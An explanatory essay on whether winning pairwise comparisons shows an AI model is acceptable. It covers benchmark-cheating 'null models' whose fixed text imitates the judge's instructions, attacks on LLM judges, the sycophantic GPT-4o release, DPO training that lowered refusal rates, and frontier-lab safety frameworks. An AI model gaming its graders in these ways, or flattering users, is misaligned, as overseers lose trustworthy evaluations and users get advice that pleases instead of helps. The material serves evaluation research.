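When a model does well in comparisons and then turns out badly, the fault may lie with the judges or with the use of comparison itself. If a helpline's annotators cannot recognise a stroke, for example, the fault lies with the judges, and having them grade answers instead of comparing them would not fix it. Well-documented failures in benchmarks, a product release and training differ in which of the two was at fault.

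### A constant answer with a high win rate

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (October 2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues entered a "null model", which ignores the question and always returns the same text, in three popular benchmarks. A version of GPT-4 judged the answers in all three. Two of the benchmarks compare a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, and the third grades each answer separately.

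| Benchmark | What the judge does | Null model | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Compares answers to 805 prompts | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Compares answers to 500 prompts | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | Grades answers to 80 prompts from 1 to 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

(The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for the length of the answers. Without it, the null model won 76.9 per cent.)

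Constant answers containing only self-praise won less than 1 per cent of comparisons. The successful text imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so the judge misread which text it was supposed to assess. An automated search then improved this text without access to the benchmarks' questions.

The win rate could not reveal the trick because it only measures how often the judge chose one side, and a very good model could also have scored 86.5 per cent. A GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 69.2 per cent of the time, compared with 65.7 per cent for a single human, but that was on ordinary answers, and the null model's text was nothing like them.

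The fault here was in the judge, not the relative standard. Zheng and colleagues expect that human annotators would give the null model a win rate of zero, and the same judge also gave it nearly full marks on MT-Bench, where grades are absolute in form. An absolute check would have caught the trick only if it bypassed that judge. For example, anyone who read two of the answers would have seen that they were identical, and a program that marked mathematics problems would have found hardly any correct.

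Zheng and colleagues tried two defences, but neither worked reliably. One was to keep the judge's real instructions secret and publish only paraphrases, and the other was to filter out improbable text.

The exact scores come from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI has since retired, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had to switch to GPT-4.1 for some of their tests in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. But later judges have had similar weaknesses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o wrongly passed answers consisting only of punctuation up to 35 per cent of the time. Reward models that the researchers had trained to reject such answers passed almost none.

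*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 13 judge models against 15 attacks, with 8 defences. No defence was best on all of robustness, ordinary usefulness and cost. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds two results from the same project. Changing the template for the judge's instructions could shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Alibaba's commercial judge resisted conventional attacks, but a combination of two methods raised the average scores it gave from about 1.5 to more than 6. So training a judge against a known trick can work well, but it offers little assurance that the judge will resist a new one.

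### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI clearly saw the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

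OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the test results the company had before the release. Its offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, which compares the new model with the existing one by giving the new one to a small number of users. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI gives no figures for the evaluations or the A/B test. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

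OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, so the company had a written absolute standard. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users.

The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested alone, but according to OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

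This was not purely a failure of comparison, because a thumbs-up rates a single answer. Both the ratings and the side-by-side votes measured whether people liked a reply when they read it. Users may have reported that accurately, but OpenAI also needed to know whether the replies were good for them. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

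A test with a fixed limit on sycophantic replies would probably have caught the problem. A comparison in which judges picked the more sycophantic of two replies, one from each version, would probably have caught it too, because the new version was noticeably more sycophantic than the old one. If both versions had been equally sycophantic, the comparison would have ended in a tie, and only the test with a fixed limit would have caught the problem.

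OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability even when A/B tests look good.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

With DPO, the judges can be right about every pair and the model can still get worse. DPO works on the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, measured in logarithms of their probabilities:

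gap(π) = log π(preferred) − log π(rejected)

loss = log(1 + e^(−τ · (gap(π) − gap(π₀))))

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and τ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from it. Training lowers the loss by making the gap wider than it was in the starting model. The formula contains no separate reward for making the preferred answer more likely.

Suppose the helpline's assistant initially tells 40 per cent of stroke callers to ring for an ambulance now, and 20 per cent to ring for one if the patient gets worse. The annotators rightly prefer the first answer. With τ = 0.1, training could end in either of these ways:

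| | Ambulance now (preferred) | Ambulance if worse (rejected) | Anything else | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.69 |
| First outcome | 60% | 3% | 37% | 0.58 |
| Second outcome | 20% | 1% | 79% | 0.58 |

In both outcomes, the preferred answer is 20 times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is the same. But in the second, half as many callers as before hear the right advice, and most hear something the annotators never compared.

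Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it can happen even when a model trains on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03 on average. This was harmless, because the probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". When they trained a smaller model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became much more likely.

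The reason lies in how a model scores words. It multiplies a vector (a list of numbers) for each word by a vector for the text so far. Training on this pair moves the text's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Suppose that the vectors have only two entries, one for agreement and one for emphasis:

| Word | Agreement | Emphasis | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 0 | +0.20 |
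| No | −1 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Never | −1.2 | 1 | −1.24 |

"No" minus "Never" is (0.2, −1), and multiplying each word's vector by this gives the last column. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. The two trained words both express disagreement, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share and leaves a slight push towards agreement. (Training also changes the words' own vectors, which this example leaves out.)

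Razin and colleagues then trained two models solely to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and refusals counted as better than compliance. The refusal rate on the training requests instead fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. In more than 70 per cent of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and in those pairs training pushed the model away from one refusal and towards a very similar one.

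A simple absolute check, counting refusals, showed that the relative objective itself had failed. The judge was probably not the cause, since a reward model had picked the better response when both were of the same type, and choosing at random gave similar results.

Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the most distinct responses prevented the drop and increased refusals. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the model for giving the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less. Razin and colleagues add that DPO has often improved models' general usefulness, so displacement may often be harmless when that is the goal.

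### Better than before and still wrong

The loss measures improvement over the starting model, so it also depends on how bad that model was. Suppose the assistant initially gives B's advice, to ring the family doctor next week, 90 per cent of the time and C's advice, to go tomorrow, 1 per cent of the time. After training on a preference for C, it gives B's advice 81 per cent of the time and C's 9 per cent. The odds of C over B have improved tenfold, as they did for the preferred answer in the ambulance example, so the loss is again 0.58. But the assistant still gives the worse advice nine times as often as the better advice.

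Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, work out how low the loss must go to correct the order. If the rejected answer starts out k times as likely as the preferred one, the loss must fall to

log(1 + k^(−τ))

For the helpline, k is 90 and the loss must fall to 0.49. For long responses, k can be extremely large. In an experiment with the model Pythia 2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the wrongly ordered pairs when the loss on held-out data was lowest.

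Yang and colleagues study policies that have improved on the starting model but still favour the rejected response. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they find that even the ideal result of RLHF would favour the rejected response in 45.5 per cent of training pairs. This is less serious than it sounds, because a model can rank a pair in the wrong order and still write good answers. A long response has a lower total probability than a short one, whatever its quality.

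They also argue that DPO and RLHF optimize for different things in these cases. RLHF balances the reward against the penalty for drift, and the best balance may leave the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. DPO keeps pushing to widen the gap, but the push weakens as the gap grows. In the helpline example, it has weakened by only about a fifth when C catches up with B. If the starting gap were −47, which is about one standard deviation in Yang and colleagues' data, the push would fall to 2 per cent of its initial strength by the time the two responses were equally likely.

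This contrast assumes that the data record one fixed winner for each pair. If they record the true share of votes instead, a formula from Chen, Malladi and colleagues gives the same result for perfect DPO and perfect RLHF. Both multiply the better answer's starting odds by (p / (1 − p))^(1/τ), where p is the share of people who prefer it. If 55 per cent prefer C, its odds improve by a factor of 7.4, but B is still about 12 times as likely. If 62 per cent prefer C, its odds improve by a factor of more than 100, and it becomes more likely than B. So the equivalence is more robust than Yang and colleagues suggest, but neither method guarantees that the model will favour the better answer.

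Their correction, constrained preference optimization, subtracts a margin from the improvement in the gap, so the loss stays high until the gap has grown further in favour of the preferred response. The margin is largest when the starting model gives both responses a low probability. Yang and colleagues prove that with a large enough margin, the best policy favours the preferred response in every training pair.

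| Test | DPO | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate adjusted for length | 25.09% | 26.57% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 28.9% | 32.6% |
| IFEval, instructions followed (strict marking) | 34.01% | 35.12% |

The first two tests are benchmarks that the null model topped. IFEval is an absolute check because it measures how often a model follows explicit instructions. The gain there was about one percentage point. The advantage was larger when Yang and colleagues first worsened the starting model by training it on rejected responses. The corrected method then had a win rate of 24 to 28 per cent on AlpacaEval, compared with 15 to 17 per cent for DPO.

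The correction still acts only on the gap, so it would treat the two outcomes in the ambulance example the same. It could also make C's advice more likely than B's while leaving both below the helpline's threshold.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, address more directly the problem that a comparison doesn't show how good either answer is. They imagine a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10, trained on pairs in which the preferred answer deserves 8 and the rejected one 6. Making the preferred answers more likely could make the model worse. The danger is realistic, because about 80 per cent of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, came from models weaker than the one they were training.

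The paper's method has two versions. One makes preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. The other makes both less likely, but lowers the rejected answers more. To choose between them, the developer has to know whether the preferred answers are better than what the model already writes, and the pairs do not contain that information.

### Learning from two bad answers

Training on pairs of weak answers can also improve a model. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed the stronger models' answers from UltraFeedback, so that even the preferred answers came from models weaker than the ones they trained. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before training. Training it to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average to 56.1, whereas DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5.

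In a larger test, they used no judge. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on pairs of answers, treating the answer from a 3-billion-parameter model as preferred and the one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model as rejected. The trained model matched Tülu 3, whose developers had used much larger models to write the answers and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements to rate them. The method worked less well when the preferred answers were much worse than the trained model's own.

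In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2025) had model judges compare wrong answers only with other wrong answers. For example, if the shortest route through a network has length 5, a route of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. The judges picked the less wrong answer at most 70.9 per cent of the time. Even so, training on their choices led to correct answers up to 7.0 per cent of the time and made the remaining wrong answers up to 9.0 per cent less wrong.

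Comparison succeeded here because a pair of answers can show the direction of improvement even when both are poor. DPO does not require the model to imitate the preferred answer, so the model can move past it, but the pair does not show how far it should go. Geng and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After they trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, its average rose to 81.1, and it made nearly every word a heading.

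The helpline could face the same problem. An assistant that has learned to prefer more urgent advice may end up telling even callers with sunburn to ring for an ambulance. Geng and colleagues tested their other models mostly on questions with known answers, which is how they knew those models had improved.

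## When does winning comparisons certify an acceptable model?

Votes comparing a model's candidate answers do not, on their own, show whether any of them is good enough. They sometimes can if we also know that judges reliably prefer acceptable answers to unacceptable ones, that some policy in the class has a known average utility, or that the model's opponent is acceptable. Establishing any of these facts requires judging answers against a fixed standard.

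### When acceptable answers reliably win

Take a single prompt and sort the possible responses into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Suppose that:

- at least one acceptable response is available;
- judges prefer every acceptable response to every unacceptable one by a margin of at least m;
- the comparison class contains every mixture of the available responses.

A policy with exploitability ε then gives an unacceptable response with probability at most ε/m. The proof compares the policy with a version of it that never gives unacceptable responses and gives the acceptable ones in the same relative proportions.

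1. Let b be the probability that the policy gives an unacceptable response. If b is 1, any acceptable response beats the policy by at least m. Then ε is at least m, and the bound holds trivially.
2. If b is below 1, the policy draws an acceptable response with probability 1 − b. The rival draws from the same mixture, so its average margin in these cases is zero.
3. With probability b, the policy draws an unacceptable response, and the rival's margin is at least m.
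4. The rival's overall margin is therefore at least b · m. No rival's margin exceeds ε, so b is at most ε/m.

Suppose ε is 0.01, so no rival wins more than 50.5 per cent of comparisons, and m is 0.2, so acceptable responses win at least 60 per cent of comparisons with unacceptable ones. The policy then gives an unacceptable response at most 5 per cent of the time. These assumptions don't support a tighter bound, because if there are only two responses and the good one wins 60 per cent of comparisons with the bad one, a policy that gives the bad one 5 per cent of the time has an exploitability of exactly 0.01.

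If exploitability is exactly zero, the policy never gives an unacceptable response, however small m is. This is close to a known result about the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a minimax winner gives only responses from this set if no two responses tie. If every acceptable response beats every unacceptable one, the whole Smith set is acceptable, even if preferences among the acceptable responses form a cycle.

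Shi and colleagues also prove that a preference model can get the sizes of the margins wrong without losing this property, as long as it picks the right winner in each pair and treats both sides symmetrically. However, a policy with small but nonzero exploitability may lack the property. If m is only 0.01, a policy with an exploitability of 0.01 could give an unacceptable response every time.

### The cost of establishing ε and m

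Testing a policy against a few rivals gives only a lower limit on its exploitability, but the bound requires an upper limit, which Brodkey and colleagues' training method provides. For one prompt with ten possible responses and a single group of users, their formula guarantees an exploitability of at most 0.01, with 95 per cent confidence, after about 48 million comparisons. That assumes each comparison is between a response from the current policy and a random alternative. Choosing both responses at random takes about five times as many. These are worst-case figures, and training might take far fewer comparisons. But even measuring one rival's margin to within 0.01 takes roughly 38,000 votes.

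Someone also has to measure m. The proof uses only the margin between the policy's own acceptable and unacceptable answers, so a developer could sample some answers, ask experts to label them, and then ask judges to compare the two kinds. But a developer who has the labels can count the unacceptable answers directly. If experts label 59 randomly drawn answers and find them all acceptable, that supports the 5 per cent bound with 95 per cent confidence. Using comparisons makes sense mainly when votes are much cheaper than expert labels and a modest number of labels is enough to show that m is large across many prompts.

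### Where the bound fails

The proof fails if the class does not include the rival that the proof relies on. Suppose the helpline's starting model tells 1 per cent of stroke callers to ring for an ambulance, and the developer limits training so that no answer can become more than ten times as likely. The best policy in this class gives the right advice to 10 per cent of stroke callers. No policy in the class beats it, so its exploitability is zero, yet it fails the other 90 per cent.

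A penalty for drifting from the starting model weakens the bound more gradually. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) proves that a rival's win rate against the penalised winner exceeds one half by at most τ times the rival's drift, where τ is the strength of the penalty. A rival that always gives one response has a drift of log(1/p), where p is the starting model's probability of giving that response. Suppose only the ambulance advice is acceptable, with m = 0.2 and τ = 0.001. If the starting model gives that advice 1 per cent of the time, the winner fails at most 4.6 per cent of stroke callers. If the starting model gives it once in a billion answers, the winner may fail up to 21 per cent. With τ = 0.01, the limit is 46 per cent in the first case, and there is no limit in the second. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium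 learning* (2026) notes that some properties of winners under the usual penalty do not carry over to other penalties.

If ε is an average over all calls, the 5 per cent bound is also an average, so an assistant could mishandle every stroke call if strokes made up 5 per cent of calls. For a type of call that makes up a share s of the total, the failure rate is only guaranteed to be at most ε/(m · s), so the assistant could fail on a quarter of the calls of a type that makes up a fifth of the total. Prompts with no acceptable response available add their full share to the failures. Even the average bound requires the class to contain a rival that drops the unacceptable answers on every prompt and changes nothing else.

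The bound also fails when most judges prefer an unacceptable answer. If six in ten judges do not recognise a stroke and prefer "see the family doctor tomorrow" to "call an ambulance", the minimax winner always gives the worse advice and has an exploitability of zero.

Elhassan and colleagues provide some evidence on how closely clinicians' votes follow their own safety ratings. In 19.8 per cent of 5,168 comparisons, the answer the clinician chose had no advantage on any safety criterion. On individual criteria, it had no advantage in 39 to 46 per cent of comparisons. But the two answers may have been equally safe in many of these pairs, so the figures do not show that clinicians prefer unsafe answers. Estimating m would require counting how often clinicians chose the acceptable answer in pairs where only one was acceptable.

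### A floor under average utility

The distortion bound can give an absolute guarantee even when judges sometimes prefer the worse answer. Under this bound, a minimax winner's average utility is at least the best available average divided by D, so the winner reaches the threshold of 0.6 if the best available average is at least 0.6 · D.

To certify a threshold of 0.6 at β = 1, where D is 1.08, the best policy has to average about 0.65. At β = 5, D is 2.53, and the best policy would have to average 1.52, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1. The ratio can no longer certify this threshold once β passes about 3.

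Brodkey and colleagues' second bound, which limits how far the winner falls short of a perfect average, does better:

| β | Best average needed, by the ratio | Best average needed, by the second bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 5 | none is enough | 0.84 |
| 10 | none is enough | 0.92 |

Both columns assume that everyone votes by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same known β, that utility runs from 0 to 1, and that the developer has found an exact minimax winner. An exploitability of 0.01 lowers the guaranteed average by about 0.02 at β = 1 and by at most about 0.01 at β = 5. If training limits or penalises drift, "best available" means the best policy that drifts no further than the winner, as Halpern and colleagues point out.

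Nobody has to find the best policy to use these bounds. The proof compares the winner with one rival, so any policy in the class will do if the developer knows its average utility. A measured win rate above one half helps as well. If policy x wins a share w of comparisons with policy y, the inequality behind the second bound gives, at β = 5:

1 − U(x) ≤ (1.25 · (1 − U(y)) − (w − 0.5)) / 0.493

Suppose graders have found that y averages 0.80. If x wins half of its comparisons with y, x must average at least 0.49. If it wins 56 per cent, it must average at least 0.61, which is above the threshold. This calculation holds even if x is not a minimax winner and no one has measured its exploitability.

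An average floor protects no single user, because high utility for some people can offset very low utility for others. The share of people below the threshold can be as large as

(1 − average) / (1 − threshold)

The average would have to be at least 0.96 to guarantee that no more than a tenth of callers fall below 0.6. Separate guarantees for smaller groups help, but some members of a group can still fall far below its average. Smaller groups also require more comparisons in total. By Brodkey and colleagues' formula, a group that makes up 1 per cent of users needs about 100 times as many as the whole population does for the same accuracy.

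### Doing no worse than an acceptable baseline

A developer who already has an acceptable policy can try to improve on it without risking much. In reinforcement learning this is called safe policy improvement. The agent usually learns from a record of past decisions and their results, without trying anything new. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states the guarantee in this form:

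value of the new policy ≥ value of the baseline − ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ

Here ζ is the permitted loss and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails because the data are unrepresentative. Knowing the baseline's quality turns this relative guarantee into an absolute one, as with low regret against a good mentor. If the helpline's nurses average 0.70 and ζ and δ are both 0.05, the new policy averages at least 0.65 with 95 per cent confidence.

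One way to get such a guarantee is to copy the baseline wherever the record has little data. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes a method that sets a minimum number of examples for each action in each situation. If the record has fewer, the new policy must take that action exactly as often as the baseline does. Suppose that for one set of symptoms the nurses send 50 per cent of callers to hospital, 45 per cent to a doctor and 5 per cent to a pharmacist, and the record has too few pharmacist cases. The new policy still sends 5 per cent to the pharmacist, and sends the other 95 per cent to either hospital or a doctor, whichever has led to better results. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as a practical alternative to methods that need a lot of data on every action in every situation.

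The guarantee applies only to the recorded reward. If the helpline recorded only how satisfied callers were at the end of the call, the new policy could match the nurses on satisfaction and still miss more strokes than they do.

#### Setting a limit on risk

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set an absolute limit on risk, such as false claims in at most 2 per cent of answers. The method uses a policy known to be safe to determine how far a newly trained one may depart from it. It caps how much more likely the new policy can make any answer than the safe one does. If the safe policy makes a false claim in 1 per cent of answers, and no answer becomes more than three times as likely, the new policy makes false claims in at most 3 per cent.

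That simple limit is often too cautious, because the answers that the new policy made more likely may be mostly good. Prinster and colleagues therefore estimate the risk at each cap by reweighting the safe policy's past answers. They start from the safest cap and loosen it only as long as every cap so far has met the risk limit, with an allowance for error. Simply picking the loosest cap that looks safe would favour estimates that happen to be too low.

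The guarantee holds for a finite amount of data, but the proof requires that the procedure change little when one data point changes. It also assumes that the world stays the same after deployment. The limit applies to average risk over all prompts, so it could still permit a high rate of false claims about strokes. Somebody also has to identify the false claims in the safe policy's past answers.

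#### The Hippocratic principle

In 2021 Kosoy proposed a baseline that needs no existing AI system, namely what the user would do alone. By this Hippocratic principle, an AI should not make things worse, in expectation and by the user's own beliefs, than leaving the user to handle them. Formally, Kosoy considers many possible worlds and requires that

the average over worlds of max(0, value if the user acts − value if the AI acts) ≤ a small tolerance

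whenever one chooses to measure the outcome. Because the formula counts only losses, a gain in one possible world cannot make up for a loss in another. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one the AI raises the value from 0.5 to 0.9, and in the other it lowers the value from 0.5 to 0.3. The AI improves the average by 0.1, but its score on the formula is also 0.1, so it fails with a tolerance of 0.01.

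An AI can satisfy the principle trivially by always handing control back to the user. Kosoy sketches a better approach, in which the AI predicts what the user might do over the next short period, ranks those plans by how likely the user would then think success to be, and picks one at random from, say, the top tenth. After each period, the user reassesses the prospects and the AI repeats the process. Some plans might raise the user's hopes only by misleading the user. If the user would stumble into such a plan 0.1 per cent of the time, choosing from the top tenth raises the chance to at most 1 per cent. Kosoy later wrote that this first version was not entirely right and offered an improved one.

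The principle gives a good reason to use such an AI rather than none, but it ensures an acceptable outcome only if the user would have done acceptably alone. If stroke callers average 0.50 without help, an assistant that leaves them at 0.50 satisfies the principle but falls short of the helpline's threshold. The principle's reliance on the user's beliefs also matters, because a caller who is certain that his father is only tired would see no harm in advice to let him rest.

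#### Winning half the votes against a refusal

A developer might try to get a similar guarantee from comparison votes. Suppose the opponent answers every question with "I can't advise on this, so I am putting you through to a nurse", and this refusal is always acceptable. A model that wins half its comparisons against this opponent appears to be at least as good as an acceptable model.

But the model could give excellent answers on half the prompts and win every vote there, then give dangerous answers on the other half and lose every vote. Its win rate would be 50 per cent, and it would fail on half the prompts. If w is the win rate against the refusal and e is the chance that a judge picks an unacceptable answer over the refusal, then

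share of unacceptable answers ≤ (1 − w) / (1 − e)

With perfect judges, the model has to win 95 per cent of comparisons to show that at most 5 per cent of its answers are unacceptable. If judges pick the unacceptable answer a fifth of the time, the same win rate shows only that at most 6.25 per cent are unacceptable. A very good model may be unable to reach 95 per cent, because judges sometimes prefer the refusal to a good answer. In the earlier sunburn example, the best answer won 82 per cent of votes against a nurse whose advice was just acceptable. If a model did equally well on every prompt, this formula could not show that its failure rate was below 18 per cent.

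If most judges prefer the refusal to an unacceptable answer, requiring the model to win at least half the votes on every prompt would catch the dangerous half. This method needs many votes per prompt and covers only the prompts in the test.

### What has to be measured directly

All of these guarantees depend on the quality of the anchor, such as the nurses, the refusal or the policy with a known average. A refusal is not acceptable if it leaves a stroke caller on hold for forty minutes. The nurses' average of 0.70 is also an estimate. If graders scored 100 calls and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, the true average could be 0.06 lower, which is more than the 0.05 gap between the guaranteed 0.65 and the threshold of 0.6.

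The judge's errors also need measuring, and random errors have different effects from systematic ones. A judge that reverses 10 per cent of its verdicts at random shrinks every margin by a fifth. This doesn't affect the ε/m bound if ε and m both come from that judge. But a developer who combines the judge's ε of 0.01 with a margin of 0.2 from error-free experts would report a limit of 5 per cent when the correct limit is 6.25 per cent. Systematic errors, such as favouring confident wording, are worse. Experts have to check the judge's verdicts on answers from the model under test to find them.

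Rare failures call for large samples of answers. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/n:

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

One observed failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the graders miss half of all failures, finding none supports a bound of only 6/n.

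The trials also have to represent the calls that matter. If one call in 500 concerns a stroke, a random sample of 3,000 calls will contain about six. Even if the model handles all six correctly, its failure rate on strokes could still be as high as 39 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, a developer needs about 300 stroke calls. These have to differ from one another as real calls do, because 300 rewordings of one call would mostly test the same answer.

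## Do developers and regulators use relative or absolute tests of safety?

Developers and regulators use both kinds of test. The main rules in force in late 2026 for the most capable AI models are absolute in form, since they require a developer to keep risk at an acceptable level. But several also let the developer rely on a comparison with an earlier model or with what competitors have released.

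### Risk has to be acceptable

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause. Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Under the code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must identify the systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable before putting a model on the market. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the process.

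This is an absolute standard, but each developer writes its own criteria for what is acceptable and has to justify them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, covers severe harms, including any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they can do. A model reaches the top tier for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI does not deploy a model if the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds "acceptable risk levels". The framework specifies amounts of harm, but its rules for accepting risk do not include a maximum probability. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

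OpenAI also treats a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed it. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. That conclusion would have been the same if every competitor had an equally capable model.

The threshold for Astra came from an older and broader document, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An update can make a threshold stricter or looser, so "below the threshold" may not mean the same thing in two successive reports.

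### Similarly safe or safer

The European code also contains a relative test, which lets a developer skip some duties if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators for such a model, provided the reference model has already been shown to comply with the code. Similarity depends partly on whether the models perform comparably on benchmarks. The exemption mostly applies to models from the same company, since developers seldom know enough about a competitor's model to make the comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the developer doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report for such a model.

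This is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive tests after a minor update. Like the guarantee of doing no worse than an acceptable baseline, it is only as sound as the original assessment of that baseline. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the provision a "pretty broad ranging clause".

The code is also relative because it sets the "state of the art" as the minimum standard for developers' methods. If the best available tests for deception are poor, a developer can use them and still miss deception. The code partly accounts for this by calling for precaution where the science cannot yet support a complete assessment.

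The AI Act uses both a relative and an absolute test to decide which models its rules on systemic risk cover. It defines systemic risk partly by reference to the most advanced models, but it also presumes that the rules cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be affected. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the fixed threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced models.

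A rule that covers only models near the current frontier saves regulators from checking hundreds of models, but a model can fall behind the frontier without becoming any safer. A model that could help someone make a weapon in 2025 could still do so in 2028, when better models exist. The usual reply is that by then the model would add little to the danger, because people could get the same help elsewhere.

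### When a competitor goes first

Marginal risk is the danger that one release adds to a world that already contains other models. The three leading American developers have all written some version of this idea into their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed the versions below in November 2025.

| Framework | What competitors' behaviour can change |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (15 April 2025) | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
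| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (22 September 2025) | Google DeepMind's adoption of the framework's protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (14 May 2025) | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |

OpenAI attached four conditions when it announced its clause in April 2025. It would first have to "rigorously confirm" that the risks had changed. It would also have to publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

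Anthropic has since replaced its policy with a third version. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy for the advocacy group Encode, complained that the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces both the complaint and the reply.

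The case for such clauses is that a developer that takes precautions its competitors don't may barely reduce the total risk. Suppose a competitor's unprotected model creates a 5 per cent chance of a major attack each year. OpenAI's comparable model would add 0.1 percentage points with strict safeguards and 0.3 with looser ones, so strict safeguards would lower the total only from 5.3 to 5.1 per cent. They would also block some legitimate requests, such as those from people defending computer systems, and customers who left as a result might go to the less careful competitor.

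Amodei makes a related argument for staying at the frontier. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible development is possible and so raises standards across the industry. He thinks this works much better when the company has one of the best models. As evidence of Anthropic's record, he cites safety measures that cost it money, such as strong safeguards against biological misuse and support for a California safety law when AI regulation was unpopular.

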